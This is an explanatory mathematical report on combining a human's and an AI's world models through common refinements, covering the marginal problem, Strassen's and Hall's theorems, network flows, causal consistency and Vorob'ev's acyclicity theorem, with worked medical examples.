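# Common refinements of two world models and the marginal compatibility problem

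## What a common refinement of two world models is

A common refinement of two world models is a third, more detailed model from which both can be recovered. It is useful when two parties describe the same situation in categories that cut across each other, so that neither description is a finer version of the other. This may well be true of a human and an AI system. The human sorts situations by distinctions that matter in human life, while the AI uses whatever distinctions helped it predict its data, and there is no general reason for the two to match. Whether a model exists that agrees with both is largely a question in probability theory, known as the marginal problem. If the two models also make claims about causes, it is also a question in causal inference.

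### Worlds, coarsening maps and refinements

A world model consists of a finite set of variables, each with finitely many values, and a probability distribution over their joint values. Some world models also contain claims about what causes what. A world assigns one value to each variable in the model and specifies nothing else, so a model with three yes-or-no variables has eight worlds.

A coarsening map is a function that sends each world of a detailed model to the world that describes it in a less detailed model. For example, a map from thermometer readings to the labels "freezing" and "not freezing" sends both −5°C and −12°C to "freezing". The detailed model is a refinement of the coarse one if the probability of each coarse world equals the total probability of the detailed worlds that the map sends to it.

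Now let P_H be the human's distribution over worlds h, and P_A the AI's distribution over worlds a. A common refinement, or joint model, is a triple: a model M with a distribution P over its worlds w, a coarsening map f_H from the worlds of M to the human's worlds, and a coarsening map f_A from the worlds of M to the AI's, such that

P_H(h) = Σ P(w) over all w with f_H(w) = h, for every h, and

P_A(a) = Σ P(w) over all w with f_A(w) = a, for every a.

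The same P has to satisfy both lines. Take a doctor whose model sorts patients by whether they are in pain, and an AI whose model sorts the same patients by whether a blood marker of inflammation is high or low. The doctor puts the probability of pain at 0.30, and the AI puts the probability of a high marker at 0.40. One joint model has four worlds with these probabilities:

| | Marker high | Marker low | Doctor's model |
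|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| No pain | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| AI's model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

Neither of the two original models refines the other. A coarsening map from the AI's worlds to the doctor's would have to send "marker high" to either "pain" or "no pain", but some patients with a high marker are in pain and others are not. A map from the doctor's worlds to the AI's fails for the same reason. The probabilities don't fit either, because merging worlds of probability 0.40 and 0.60 cannot produce a world of probability 0.30.

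The categories of two world models never prevent a joint model, because any two partitions of the same set have a common refinement. A partition divides a set into cells that do not overlap, and the cells of this refinement are the nonempty intersections of a cell of the first partition with a cell of the second. It is the coarsest partition that refines both, since a cell that lies inside one cell of each must lie inside their intersection. A joint model still needs probabilities for the new cells, and causal relations among them, that agree with both models.

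The two models in the example have many common refinements. If t is the probability of pain together with a high marker, the other three cells must hold 0.30 − t, 0.40 − t and 0.30 + t, and all four are nonnegative for every t from 0 to 0.30. Setting t = 0.12 makes pain and marker independent. An independent solution always exists when each source gives probabilities only for its own variables, as Jha and Nechita (2024) point out for yes-or-no variables in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*. So two models always have a common refinement if nothing is specified about how they relate, though the independent refinement is uninformative.

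A joint model may not exist once we add the correspondence, the list of pairs (human's world, AI's world) that can hold at the same time. Suppose that every patient with a high marker is in pain. Then the cell "no pain, marker high" is empty, so t has to be 0.40. But t can't exceed the doctor's figure of 0.30, so no joint model exists. If instead every patient in pain has a high marker, t = 0.30 is the only solution.

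### Why anyone wants one

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong came to such questions through a problem about values. People state what they want in their own categories, and those categories may be missing from the model an AI ends up using. His *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts from 2020 and 2021, sets out a formalism for moving from one imperfect model to another.

*Generalised models as a category* defines a generalised model as a set F of features, a set E of environments (the combinations of feature values that the model covers) and a distribution Q. A feature may have no value, as with the temperature of a room that does not exist, or several values at once. Q may also be partial. For example, the ideal gas law gives temperature from pressure, volume and amount of gas, but it does not give the probability of any particular pressure. A world model is the special case in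 which every variable has exactly one value and the probabilities cover everything and sum to one.

Armstrong's idea of refinement also differs in that it allows the new model to correct the old one, whereas a common refinement in the strict sense must reproduce it. In *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), a refinement comes with a map q from the environments of the new model onto all those of the old, but the new probabilities need only be at least as good as the old ones, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. The later post *Generalised models: imperfect morphisms and informational entropy* (2021) also covers the strict case. There, a coarsening preserves probabilities when they add up exactly as above, and two models whose probabilities fit together along a correspondence are "different, consistent, facets" of one underlying model, which Armstrong proved to exist. He added that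 Newtonian mechanics and relativity are not related in this way, because the two theories disagree and relativity is more accurate.

Given the coarsening map f_H, a reward function R on the human's worlds extends to the joint model by R′(w) = R(f_H(w)) for each joint world w. Armstrong calls R′ a refactoring of R. Suppose the doctor's reward is −1 for a patient in pain and 0 otherwise. Then both pain cells of the table get −1, whatever the marker. An AI that sees only the marker can calculate the expected reward for a patient whose marker is high as −0.25/0.40 = −0.625. But this figure depends on t and runs from 0 to −0.75 across the permitted range. The map alone therefore does little to determine the expected reward, which depends mainly on the probabilities of the joint cells.

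A common refinement maps each of its worlds to some human world, so it presupposes that somebody has already decided how the human's categories apply there. Consistent probabilities don't determine how they apply, and a new model may contain situations for which the old categories have no agreed answer. Armstrong says that a refinement splinters a reward function when there is no unique natural way to carry the function over. One of his examples of a feature that splinters is happiness, once it no longer coincides with the human smile.

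### The marginal problem

A marginal is the distribution that a joint distribution gives to a subset of its variables, obtained by summing over all values of the rest. The marginal problem is to determine whether given distributions over overlapping sets of variables are all marginals of a single joint distribution. Jha and Nechita trace the problem back to Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951, while Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, credit Vorob'ev and Kellerer. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, wrote with game theory in mind and found exactly which overlap patterns guarantee that a joint distribution exists whenever the given distributions agree on their shared variables. Kellerer published several papers on marginal problems in 1964, including *Verteilungsfunktionen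 mit gegebenen Marginalverteilungen* ("distribution functions with given marginal distributions").

A piece is a set of variables together with the distribution that one source assigns to them. The scheme is the list of variable sets that the pieces cover, without their probabilities. Pieces are pairwise consistent if every two of them give the same distribution to the variables they share. For a piece P_S over the set S and a piece P_T over the set T, this means that summing P_S over the variables outside T gives the same result as summing P_T over the variables outside S. Pieces are compatible if a single joint distribution has each of them as a marginal.

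Compatible pieces are pairwise consistent, since each shared marginal comes from the same joint distribution. The converse fails, and Jha and Nechita give about the smallest example possible. Take three yes-or-no variables X1, X2 and X3. The human's model has X1 and X2 always different, with each of the two possible combinations at probability 1/2. The AI's model has the same relation between X2 and X3, and a data set that both parties accept has it between X1 and X3. Any two of these pieces share one variable, and both give it probability 1/2, so they are pairwise consistent. Yet no joint distribution exists, because three variables with two values between them cannot all differ. One can put this as an inequality. In every world at most two of the three pairs differ, so every joint distribution satisfies

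P(X1 ≠ X2) + P(X2 ≠ X3) + P(X1 ≠ X3) ≤ 2,

and the three pieces bring the left side to 3. An inequality that all joint distributions satisfy and the given pieces violate is a certificate of incompatibility. Anyone can check it without repeating the search for a joint model.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these concepts. The terms above are closest to those in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020), which derives Vorob'ev's theorem from a more general result.

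| Work | Scheme | Pairwise consistent | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorob'ev | complex | consistent | extendable |
| Jha and Nechita | hypergraph | agreeing on intersections | G-compatible |
| *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* | hypergraph | pairwise consistent | globally consistent |

*Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems* (2011) calls the scheme a "marginal scenario" and calls compatible pieces a "non-contextual" marginal model. *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2016) distinguishes two tasks. The marginal satisfiability problem is to decide whether specific distributions are compatible. The marginal constraint problem leaves the probabilities as parameters and asks what conditions they must meet to be compatible. The first task is enough for one human model and one AI model with known numbers. The second is useful when the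 numbers are uncertain or keep changing, because the same conditions can be used to check any values.

### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

A doctor cannot work out from the table of pain and markers alone how a drug that lowers the marker would affect pain, because that requires a causal model. Two parties can agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about the drug's effect.

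A structural causal model consists of a set of equations, one for each variable, and a distribution over random terms. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a random term. Gresele and colleagues write it as V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the direct causes of V_i and U_i for its random term. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the U's. If arrows drawn from each cause to its effects form no loop, the model fixes a single distribution over the variables. But models with different equations can fix the same distribution. For example, the table can come from a model in which pain depends on the marker or from one in which the marker depends on pain.

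An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. It replaces the equation for X with X=x and leaves the other equations unchanged. If the random terms are independent, which excludes hidden common causes, do(marker=low) lowers the probability of pain from 0.30 to 0.05/0.60, about 0.08, when the marker is a cause of pain. The probability stays at 0.30 when pain is a cause of the marker.

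A counterfactual concerns a case whose outcome one already knows. Gresele and colleagues describe a patient, Alice, who took a treatment and wonders what her chances of recovery would have been without it. A randomised trial gives the average effect over a population, and nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. To compute the answer from a structural causal model, one updates the distribution of the random terms on what happened, makes the intervention, and runs the equations again. A two-variable example from their paper shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of equations. Let X be 1 if a patient takes a treatment, Z be 1 if the patient recovers, and M be a fair coin with values 0 and 1. In one model Z := M. In the other Z := X ⊕ M, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", so the treatment flips the coin's result. Under both models half the patients recover with the treatment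 and half without it, in records and in experiments alike, so no amount of data on X and Z alone can distinguish the models. But if a treated patient recovered, the first model implies that M was 1 and the patient would have recovered anyway, while the second implies that M was 0 and the patient would not have recovered without the treatment.

A joint model may therefore have to meet any of three requirements. It matches observations if its coarsening maps return the two original distributions, which is all that a common refinement requires by definition. It matches interventions if it also gives the right distribution after every do(X=x) that either original model covers. The third requirement, which Gresele and colleagues call counterfactual consistency, is that all the counterfactual distributions of the smaller model coincide with those the joint model implies for the same variables.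 Each requirement includes the one before it, since an intervention is a counterfactual with nothing observed beforehand, and an observation is an intervention that sets nothing. The right requirement depends on the use. Matching observations is enough for passive prediction, but an AI that chooses actions by the doctor's values also needs a model that matches interventions, because it must predict whether lowering the marker relieves pain. Counterfactuals are needed for questions about individual cases, such as whether a given treatment harmed a given patient.

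In practice, the first step is to list the variables of each model, the distributions over them, the correspondence, any further pieces that both parties accept, and the causal claims that the purpose calls for. The next step is to decide whether all of these can hold together. If they can, the next task is to build a joint model, which usually means choosing among many, as with the free number t. The joint model still needs testing, because the pieces come from finite samples or from answers that a human or an AI gave, and both contain errors. If there is no joint model, or if the tests count against the claims behind it, a piece, a restriction in the correspondence or a causal claim has to be dropped.

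## Joining two distributions through a correspondence between their worlds

Two distributions always have a joint model when every pair of worlds is possible, but they may have none when the correspondence excludes some pairs. If both distributions are complete, meaning that each gives a probability to every world of its own model, we can determine whether a joint model exists by comparing probabilities.

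### The existence theorem

Write r for the correspondence, the set of pairs (h, a) that can hold at the same time. For a set E of the human's worlds, r(E) is the set of the AI's worlds that can hold together with at least one world in E. A joint model may contain more detail than these pairs, but merging all of its worlds that map to the same pair still leaves both original models recoverable. So it is enough to look for a distribution P over pairs that has P_H and P_A as its marginals and gives probability zero to every pair outside r. Probability theorists call a joint distribution with two prescribed marginals a coupling. The theorem is that such a P exists if and only if

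P_H(E) ≤ P_A(r(E)) for every set E of the human's worlds.

Armstrong proved this for world models in 2021. Strassen had studied the problem in much greater generality in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), and the statement above is the finite case of what is now called Strassen's theorem.

If P respects r, then whenever the human's world lies in E, the AI's world lies in r(E), so the second event is at least as probable as the first. The converse is the useful direction. If the inequality holds for every set E, then there is a joint distribution that respects r.

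The condition looks lopsided, since it only mentions sets of the human's worlds. Armstrong in fact requires a second inequality, P_A(F) ≤ P_H(r⁻¹(F)) for every set F of the AI's worlds, where r⁻¹(F) contains the human's worlds that can hold together with at least one world in F. He needs both because the probabilities in his models don't have to sum to 1. When they do, the first inequality implies the second. To see this, take any F and let E be the set of the human's worlds outside r⁻¹(F). No world in E can go with a world in F, so r(E) lies entirely outside F, and

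1 − P_H(r⁻¹(F)) = P_H(E) ≤ P_A(r(E)) ≤ 1 − P_A(F).

Rearranging gives P_A(F) ≤ P_H(r⁻¹(F)). The argument needs only equal totals. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) has the same requirement in its theorem, which covers distributions that sum to less than 1. The argument fails if the totals differ. For example, if each model has a single world, with weight 1 for the human and 2 for the AI, the first inequality holds, but no joint distribution can have both totals.

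### A patient with two descriptions

Suppose a human describes a patient as comfortable, with probability 0.7, or distressed, with probability 0.3. An AI monitoring the same patient uses three states, a1, a2 and a3, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A comfortable patient may be in a1 or a2, and a distressed patient in a2 or a3. Neither description refines the other, because a2 can occur with both of the human's words and each word covers two of the AI's states.

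Apart from the empty set and the set of all worlds, there are only two sets E to check. For E = {comfortable} the condition is 0.7 ≤ 0.5 + 0.3, and for E = {distressed} it is 0.3 ≤ 0.3 + 0.2. Both hold, so there is a joint distribution. State a1 goes only with comfortable, so that pair must get all of a1's probability, 0.5. State a3 goes only with distressed, so that pair must get 0.2. The remaining 0.2 for comfortable and 0.1 for distressed come from a2, which has probability 0.3.

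| | a1 | a2 | a3 | Human's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 0.5 | 0.2 | excluded | 0.7 |
| Distressed | excluded | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AI's model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each step was forced, so this is the only joint distribution, although in general there are many.

If the human's probabilities change to 0.85 for comfortable and 0.15 for distressed, and everything else stays the same, no joint distribution on r exists. State a3 has probability 0.2 but can only go with distressed, which has probability 0.15. Equivalently, comfortable has probability 0.85 but can only go with a1 and a2, which have a combined probability of 0.8. Every joint distribution on r requires P_A(a3) ≤ P_H(distressed), and here 0.2 > 0.15. This violated inequality is a certificate of incompatibility that a reader can check without knowing anything else about either model. More generally, if p is the human's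 probability of comfortable, a joint distribution exists exactly when p ≤ 0.8 and 1 − p ≤ 0.5, which means 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 0.8.

### Moving probability along alternating paths

Armstrong's proof constructs a joint distribution and then corrects it. For each human world h with positive probability, Armstrong picks one AI world that can go with h and puts all of h's probability on that pair. Such an AI world always exists, because otherwise the condition for the single world h would be P_H(h) ≤ 0. The resulting distribution has the right marginal for the human, but it usually gives some AI worlds too much probability and others too little.

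In the patient example with the original figures, the draft might put all of comfortable on a1 and all of distressed on a2. Then a1 has 0.7 instead of 0.5, a2 has the correct 0.3, and a3 has 0 instead of 0.2. The surplus on a1 can't move directly to a3, because no comfortable patient is in a3, but we can move 0.2 of comfortable from a1 to a2 and 0.2 of distressed from a2 to a3. This leaves the total on a2 and the human's marginal unchanged, and the result is the table above.

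In general, the path starts at an AI world with too much probability and moves to a human world that forms a pair of positive probability with it. From that human world it moves to another AI world that r allows, then to a human world that forms a pair of positive probability with this one, and so on, until it reaches an AI world with too little probability. The amount to move is the smallest of the surplus at the start, the shortage at the end, and the probabilities of the pairs that lose probability. The total error, the sum of the absolute differences on the AI's side, then falls by twice that amount.

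We still have to show that such a path exists whenever there is an error. Let a be an AI world with a surplus, and let A* be the set of AI worlds that paths from a can reach, including a itself. Let H* be the set of human worlds on those paths. Every human world that has some probability on A* belongs to H*, and every AI world that r allows for a world in H* belongs to A*, because either one would extend a path. So the draft puts exactly P_H(H*) on A*, and by the condition this is at most P_A(r(H*)), which is P_A(A*). The worlds in A* therefore don't have too much probability in total. Since a has too much, some other world in A* must have too little, and a path leads to it.

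Armstrong finishes with a continuity argument. Among all the drafts with the right human marginal, one has the smallest error, and that error must be zero because otherwise another move would reduce it. *Strassens theorem* (Jukna and Sergeev, 2025) gives a similar proof, but lets both marginals fall short at first. It takes the draft that places as much probability as possible without exceeding either marginal, and uses alternating moves to show that this draft places all the probability.

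Jukna and Sergeev treat the case in which r is an order, which leaves far fewer sets to check. Suppose the doctor and the AI both grade pain from 0 to 10, and the AI's grade is never below the doctor's. Then we only need to check that, for each grade k from 1 to 10, the doctor's probability of a grade of at least k is no higher than the AI's. This takes ten comparisons, instead of one for each of the more than two thousand subsets of the eleven grades.

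If the condition fails, the repair gets stuck at a point that identifies a violated inequality. Suppose comfortable has probability 0.85 and distressed has 0.15, and the repair again starts with comfortable on a1 and distressed on a2. The first move takes 0.15 of comfortable from a1 to a2, filling the shortfall there. The second takes 0.15 from a1 to a3 by way of a2, which leaves only comfortable on a2. Now a1 still has 0.05 too much and a3 has 0.05 too little, but comfortable can't move to a3, so the repair stops. The set reachable from a1 is {a1, a2}, the only human world with probability on it is comfortable, and the inequality for comfortable, 0.85 ≤ 0.8, is false.

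### Matchings and flows

Hall's marriage theorem, from 1935, is the same result for objects that can't be split. Given two groups of equal size and a list of permitted partners, everyone can have a different permitted partner if and only if every subset of the first group has, in total, at least as many permitted partners as members. If both models have n worlds, each with probability 1/n, Strassen's condition becomes Hall's.

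*Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2022) derives Hall's and Strassen's theorems directly from each other. The derivation of Strassen's theorem from Hall's copies each world in proportion to its probability. In our example, ten cards represent the human's distribution, seven labelled "comfortable" and three "distressed", and another ten represent the AI's, five labelled a1, three a2 and two a3. A perfect matching of the two sets that respects r gives a joint distribution in which each matched pair contributes probability 0.1. This works for any rational probabilities, and a limiting argument extends it to the rest.

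Koperberg also proves that if the condition holds for r, one can remove pairs from r until the remaining links between worlds contain no loop, without breaking the condition. A loop-free diagram with at least one link has a world with only one partner. That pair must get the world's whole probability. One then removes the world, subtracts its probability from the partner's, and repeats, as in the patient example. A loop-free diagram on m + n worlds has at most m + n − 1 links. So if two models with m and n worlds have any joint distribution on r, they also have one in which at most m + n − 1 pairs have positive probability.

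For larger models one would use maximum flow. Build a network with a source, a node for each human world, a node for each AI world and a sink. The arc from the source to h has capacity P_H(h), the arc from a to the sink has capacity P_A(a), and an arc of unlimited capacity runs from h to a for each pair in r. A joint distribution on r is a flow of total size 1. The max-flow min-cut theorem, due to Ford and Fulkerson, equates the largest flow with the smallest total capacity of arcs whose removal separates source from sink. A cut of finite capacity can't include the unlimited arcs. If it leaves the worlds in E connected to the source, it has to cut the source arcs of all other human worlds and the sink arcs of everything in r(E), at a cost of at least

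1 − P_H(E) + P_A(r(E)).

The cut for E has capacity at least 1 for every E exactly when Strassen's condition holds, which gives a second proof of the theorem. With the figures 0.85 and 0.15, the cut for E = {comfortable} has capacity 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.95, so 0.05 of the probability can't cross it.

The connections among these results are old. *Hall's marriage theorem* (2025), a survey, starts with equivalent results that other mathematicians stated before Hall, then covers the max-flow min-cut theorem and the duality theorem of linear programming. *Network Flow and Systems of Representatives* derives Hall's condition from network flow and notes that the method also yields explicit algorithms. These are useful here because a model with n worlds has 2ⁿ sets E, so checking the condition set by set is impractical for all but small models. A flow algorithm finds either a joint distribution or a violated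 set in time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of arcs. Large models are still difficult because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of worlds.

This report defines world models as finite, but *Submodular setfunctions on sigma-algebras, version 2* (2023) proves a version of the condition for infinite sets. In that version, the joint measure need only be finitely additive, meaning that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities.

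### Models that share variables

Two models often share some variables. Let the human's worlds be pairs (h, s) and the AI's worlds pairs (s, a), where s gives the values of the shared variables. Under the natural correspondence, a human world and an AI world can both hold exactly when they have the same s.

By Strassen's condition, two complete models are then compatible if and only if they have the same distribution over what they share. To show that this is necessary, let E be all the human's worlds with a particular value s. Then r(E) is all the AI's worlds with that value, and the condition is P_H(s) ≤ P_A(s). Both sides sum to 1 over all values of s, so they must be equal for every s. Conversely, suppose they are equal for every s, and let E be any set of the human's worlds. Then r(E) is all the AI's worlds whose value of s occurs in E. The AI's probability for r(E) equals the human's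 probability that s takes one of those values, which is at least the human's probability for E, so the condition holds.

In this case there is even a formula for a joint distribution:

P(h, s, a) = P_H(h, s) · P_A(s, a) / P(s),

with the value 0 wherever P(s) = 0. Summing over a turns P_A(s, a) into P(s), which cancels and leaves P_H(h, s). Summing over h leaves P_A(s, a) in the same way. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* derives the formula from a two-step sampling procedure: draw (h, s) from the first model, then draw a from the second model given that value of s. The result is one joint distribution among many, the one that makes h and a independent once s is known.

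For example, suppose the doctor's model covers pain and infection, and the AI's covers infection and the blood marker. Both put the probability of infection at 0.2. The doctor's model assigns 0.15 to pain with infection and 0.15 to pain without it. The AI's assigns 0.16 to a high marker with infection and 0.24 to a high marker without it. The formula gives 0.15 × 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.12 for pain, infection and a high marker together, and 0.15 × 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.045 for pain and a high marker without infection. If the AI's model had put infection at 0.21, no joint distribution would exist. The theorem requires the two models to agree exactly on the probability of infection, which separately estimated models will rarely do.

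The formula can give fractions of a patient when the models are registers of actual patients. For example, a doctor's register might list two infected patients, one in pain and one not, and the laboratory's register might list the same two, one with a high marker and one with a low marker. The formula then puts half a patient in each of the four combinations. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency*, show that two tables of whole-number counts have a joint table of whole numbers exactly when they agree on the shared columns. Their proof uses the fact that a network with whole-number capacities has a maximum flow in whole numbers. The example has two such joint tables. In one, the patient in pain has the high marker, and in the other, the patient without pain has it.

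If r excludes some pairs of worlds with equal values of s, as well as all pairs with unequal values, the two distributions must still agree on the shared variables, but this may no longer be enough. One then has to apply the existence theorem separately for each value of s, to the conditional distributions P_H(h | s) and P_A(a | s).

### How a conflict can enter

Vorob'ev's obstruction occurs when marginal distributions agree wherever they overlap but have no joint distribution. It never arises for two complete models linked only by their shared variables, because the formula requires only that the models agree on those variables. It can still arise between a human and an AI in at least three ways.

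*Beliefs held in fragments.* People rarely have a probability for every combination of variables. Suppose a doctor believes that the binary variables X1 and X2 differ in 90% of cases and that X2 and X3 differ in 90% of cases, but has never considered all three together. The AI's model has X1 and X3 differing in 90% of cases, and everyone gives each variable probability 1/2. No two of these pieces disagree about a shared variable, but the three probabilities of differing add up to 2.7, and in any joint distribution they can add up to at most 2. If the doctor had a complete distribution over the three variables, it would have to put the probability that X1 and X3 differ at 0.2 or less, and comparing this directly with the AI's 0.9 would reveal the disagreement. Asking people to complete their models therefore makes this kind of conflict easy to find, though it does not remove it.

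*A third source that links the two vocabularies.* A source of this kind caused the earlier conflict among the three yes-or-no variables that were all supposed to differ. The human's model and the AI's have a joint distribution, but X1 and X3 are always equal in it and always different in the data set that both parties accept. A correspondence is a weak third source, since it rules out certain pairs and gives no frequencies for the rest, which is why r alone could cause the conflict over a3.

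Causal claims restrict the joint distribution in ways that neither table of probabilities shows. In the example of pain, infection and the marker, suppose that r also excludes patients who have pain and a high marker but no infection. The probabilities allow this because about 19% of uninfected patients are in pain and 30% have a high marker, so the two groups need not overlap. Now add the causal claim that infection is the only common cause of pain and the marker, and that neither affects the other. Pain and the marker must then be independent given infection, so the formula above gives the only possible joint distribution. It assigns probability 0.045 to the combination that r excludes. No joint model therefore satisfies the causal claim, even though both distributions and the correspondence are compatible without it.

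### Where the correspondence comes from

The theorem takes r as given, but in practice someone has to specify it. Some of it follows from definitions, such as "freezing" meaning a temperature below zero, and some from variables the two models share. To find the rest, one can collect paired records, in which the doctor's word and the AI's state refer to the same patient at the same time, or ask a person to examine cases of each AI state and say which words apply. Both methods can go wrong. For example, a pair with a true probability of 1% will be missing from a hundred independent records about 37% of the time, and treating missing pairs as impossible would then wrongly exclude it.

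Leaving a real pair out of r can make compatible distributions appear incompatible. With the figures 0.85 and 0.15, no joint distribution existed because r paired a3 only with distressed. But a3 might also occur in some comfortable patients, for example because a drug affects the sensor. Once r includes this pair, a joint distribution exists, and it must give the new pair a probability of at least 0.05.

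Including a pair that never occurs can hide a conflict. With the original figures, 0.7 and 0.3, suppose that distressed patients are never in a2. Then the probability of comfortable, 0.7, would have to equal the combined probability of a1 and a2, which is 0.8. If r includes the pair of distressed and a2, it hides this conflict. If r allows every pair, there is never any conflict, which is why *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* remarks that "the mere existence of a coupling yields little information". Adding pairs to r can only make a joint distribution easier to find, so someone who adds pairs until the conflict disappears learns very little from its disappearance.

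Koperberg gives a version of the theorem that allows pairs outside r to have total probability up to ε. A joint distribution that puts probability at least 1 − ε on r exists if and only if P_H(E) ≤ P_A(r(E)) + ε for every E. The largest value of P_H(E) − P_A(r(E)) over all sets E is therefore the smallest probability that a joint distribution can put on excluded pairs. For the figures 0.85 and 0.15 it is 0.05. We can't tell from this number whether the error is in r, in the human's probabilities or in the AI's. Armstrong discusses a related case of imperfect correspondences in which the distributions themselves may be wrong.

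Some errors in r do not affect whether a joint distribution exists. Two fair coins have a joint distribution in which they always agree and another in which they always differ. Similarly, if the human says "distressed" half the time and the AI is in state b1 half the time, a joint distribution exists whether r matches distress with b1 or with the other state, b2. If r matches them the wrong way round, a reward function carried over to the joint model would penalise the comfortable patients, even though the joint model's marginals would still exactly equal the two original distributions.

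Further shared variables can expose such a reversal. Suppose half the patients have an infection. The human calls 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others distressed, and the AI puts 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others in b1. The correct r passes the test within each group. The reversed r fails among the infected because it pairs distress, which has probability 0.9 in that group, with b2, which has probability 0.1. But if distress and b1 are each equally common with and without infection, the reversed r passes again.

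## Vorob'ev's theorem on when agreement on overlaps is enough

Two complete models that agree on the variables they share always have a joint distribution, but three or more may not. Whether agreement on the overlaps is enough depends on the scheme, which is the list of variable sets that the models cover. Vorob'ev's theorem identifies exactly the schemes for which agreement is enough.

### The theorem and the reduction procedure

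Vorob'ev's theorem is that a scheme is acyclic if and only if every pairwise consistent family of distributions on it has a joint distribution. He called acyclic schemes "regular". *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), a review of a related problem in quantum physics, dates his statement of the theorem to 1959 and his proof to 1962. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (Xu and Cabello, 2018) credits Kellerer with an independent proof.

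Suppose a doctor judges whether a patient is in distress, and call this judgement X. Both the doctor's model and the AI's contain a blood marker Y, which is high or low. The AI's model also contains a state Z, with values 0 and 1, for which the doctor has no word. The doctor's piece covers {X,Y} and the AI's piece covers {Y,Z}. If a hospital also records X and Z together for the same patients, this adds a piece over {X,Z}.

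To find out whether a scheme is acyclic, repeat two operations for as long as either applies:

1. Remove a variable that occurs in only one set.
2. Remove a set that lies inside another set.

The scheme is acyclic if nothing is left at the end. This procedure is known as Graham's algorithm, or the GYO algorithm, because Graham designed one version of it in 1979 and Yu and Ozsoyoglu designed another the same year. The order of the operations does not affect the result, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the scheme.

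We start with {X,Y} and {Y,Z}. X occurs only in the human's set, so we remove it, which leaves {Y} and {Y,Z}. Since {Y} lies inside {Y,Z}, we remove {Y}. Y and Z now occur in only one set, so we remove both. Nothing is left, so the scheme is acyclic.

With the log, the scheme is {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {X,Z}. Each variable occurs in two sets and no set lies inside another, so the procedure cannot take a first step, and the scheme is cyclic.

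Cycles are harder to see in larger schemes. One example is {A,B,C}, {B,D,E} and {C,E,F}, a scheme of the kind that Budroni, Miklin and Chaves (2016) work through in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals*. The procedure removes A, D and F, then stops at {B,C}, {B,E} and {C,E}, which is the same triangle with different letters. If we add a fourth set, {B,C,E}, it contains all three pairs, and the scheme reduces to nothing. Adding a set can therefore make a cyclic scheme acyclic, whereas adding an edge to an ordinary graph never removes a cycle.

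The procedure uses only the names of the variables. Barbosa (2014) notes in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* that it doesn't depend on the probabilities or on how many values each variable has, as long as each has at least two.

### Building the joint distribution for an acyclic scheme

If the scheme is acyclic and the pieces agree on their overlaps, we can build a joint distribution by adding one piece at a time in a suitable order. Whatever each new set shares with the union of the earlier sets must lie inside a single one of those earlier sets. A scheme that has such an order has the running intersection property.

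The order is the reverse of the one in which the reduction procedure removes the sets. Suppose the procedure removes what is left of a set S because it lies inside another set T. Any variable that S had already lost occurred in no other remaining set, so everything S shares with the remaining sets is still in what is left of S, and therefore also in T. The remaining sets, including T, are the ones that come before S in the reversed list.

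Number the sets S₁ to Sₘ in this order and start with the piece over S₁. Suppose we already have a distribution Pᵢ₋₁ over all the variables in S₁ to Sᵢ₋₁, with the first i − 1 pieces as its marginals. Let D be the set of variables that Sᵢ shares with these earlier sets. By the choice of order, D lies inside one of them, say Sⱼ. Pᵢ₋₁ therefore gives D the same distribution as the piece over Sⱼ does, and since the pieces are pairwise consistent, so does the piece over Sᵢ. We now have two complete distributions that agree on everything they share, and the formula from the case of two models applies:

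Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ · P(Sᵢ) / P(D),

where P(Sᵢ) is the new piece and P(D) is its marginal on D. As in that case, the result has both Pᵢ₋₁ and the new piece as marginals, so it has all the earlier pieces as marginals too. After the last step, Pₘ has every piece as a marginal, which proves this half of the theorem. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* describes the construction as "gluing together" distributions on their intersection.

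For example, let W be whether the patient receives a painkiller within the hour, and suppose that a treatment record covers {Z,W}. The scheme {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {Z,W} is acyclic, and the order in which it is written here will do. Suppose the pieces contain these probabilities:

| Piece | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human's | distress and high marker | 0.2 |
| Human's and AI's | high marker | 0.4 |
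| AI's | high marker and Z = 1 | 0.3 |
| AI's and treatment record | Z = 1 | 0.4 |
| Treatment record | Z = 1 and painkiller | 0.2 |

The joint probability of distress, a high marker, Z = 1 and a painkiller is then 0.2 × (0.3/0.4) × (0.2/0.4) = 0.075. Each fraction is a conditional probability, so the joint distribution is a product of conditionals. This is only one of many joint distributions with the given pieces.

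Combining the pieces in a bad order can make the construction fail even though a joint distribution exists. If we start with {X,Y} and {Z,W}, which share no variables, the formula makes them independent. The probability of a high marker and Z = 1 is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which conflicts with the 0.3 in the AI's piece.

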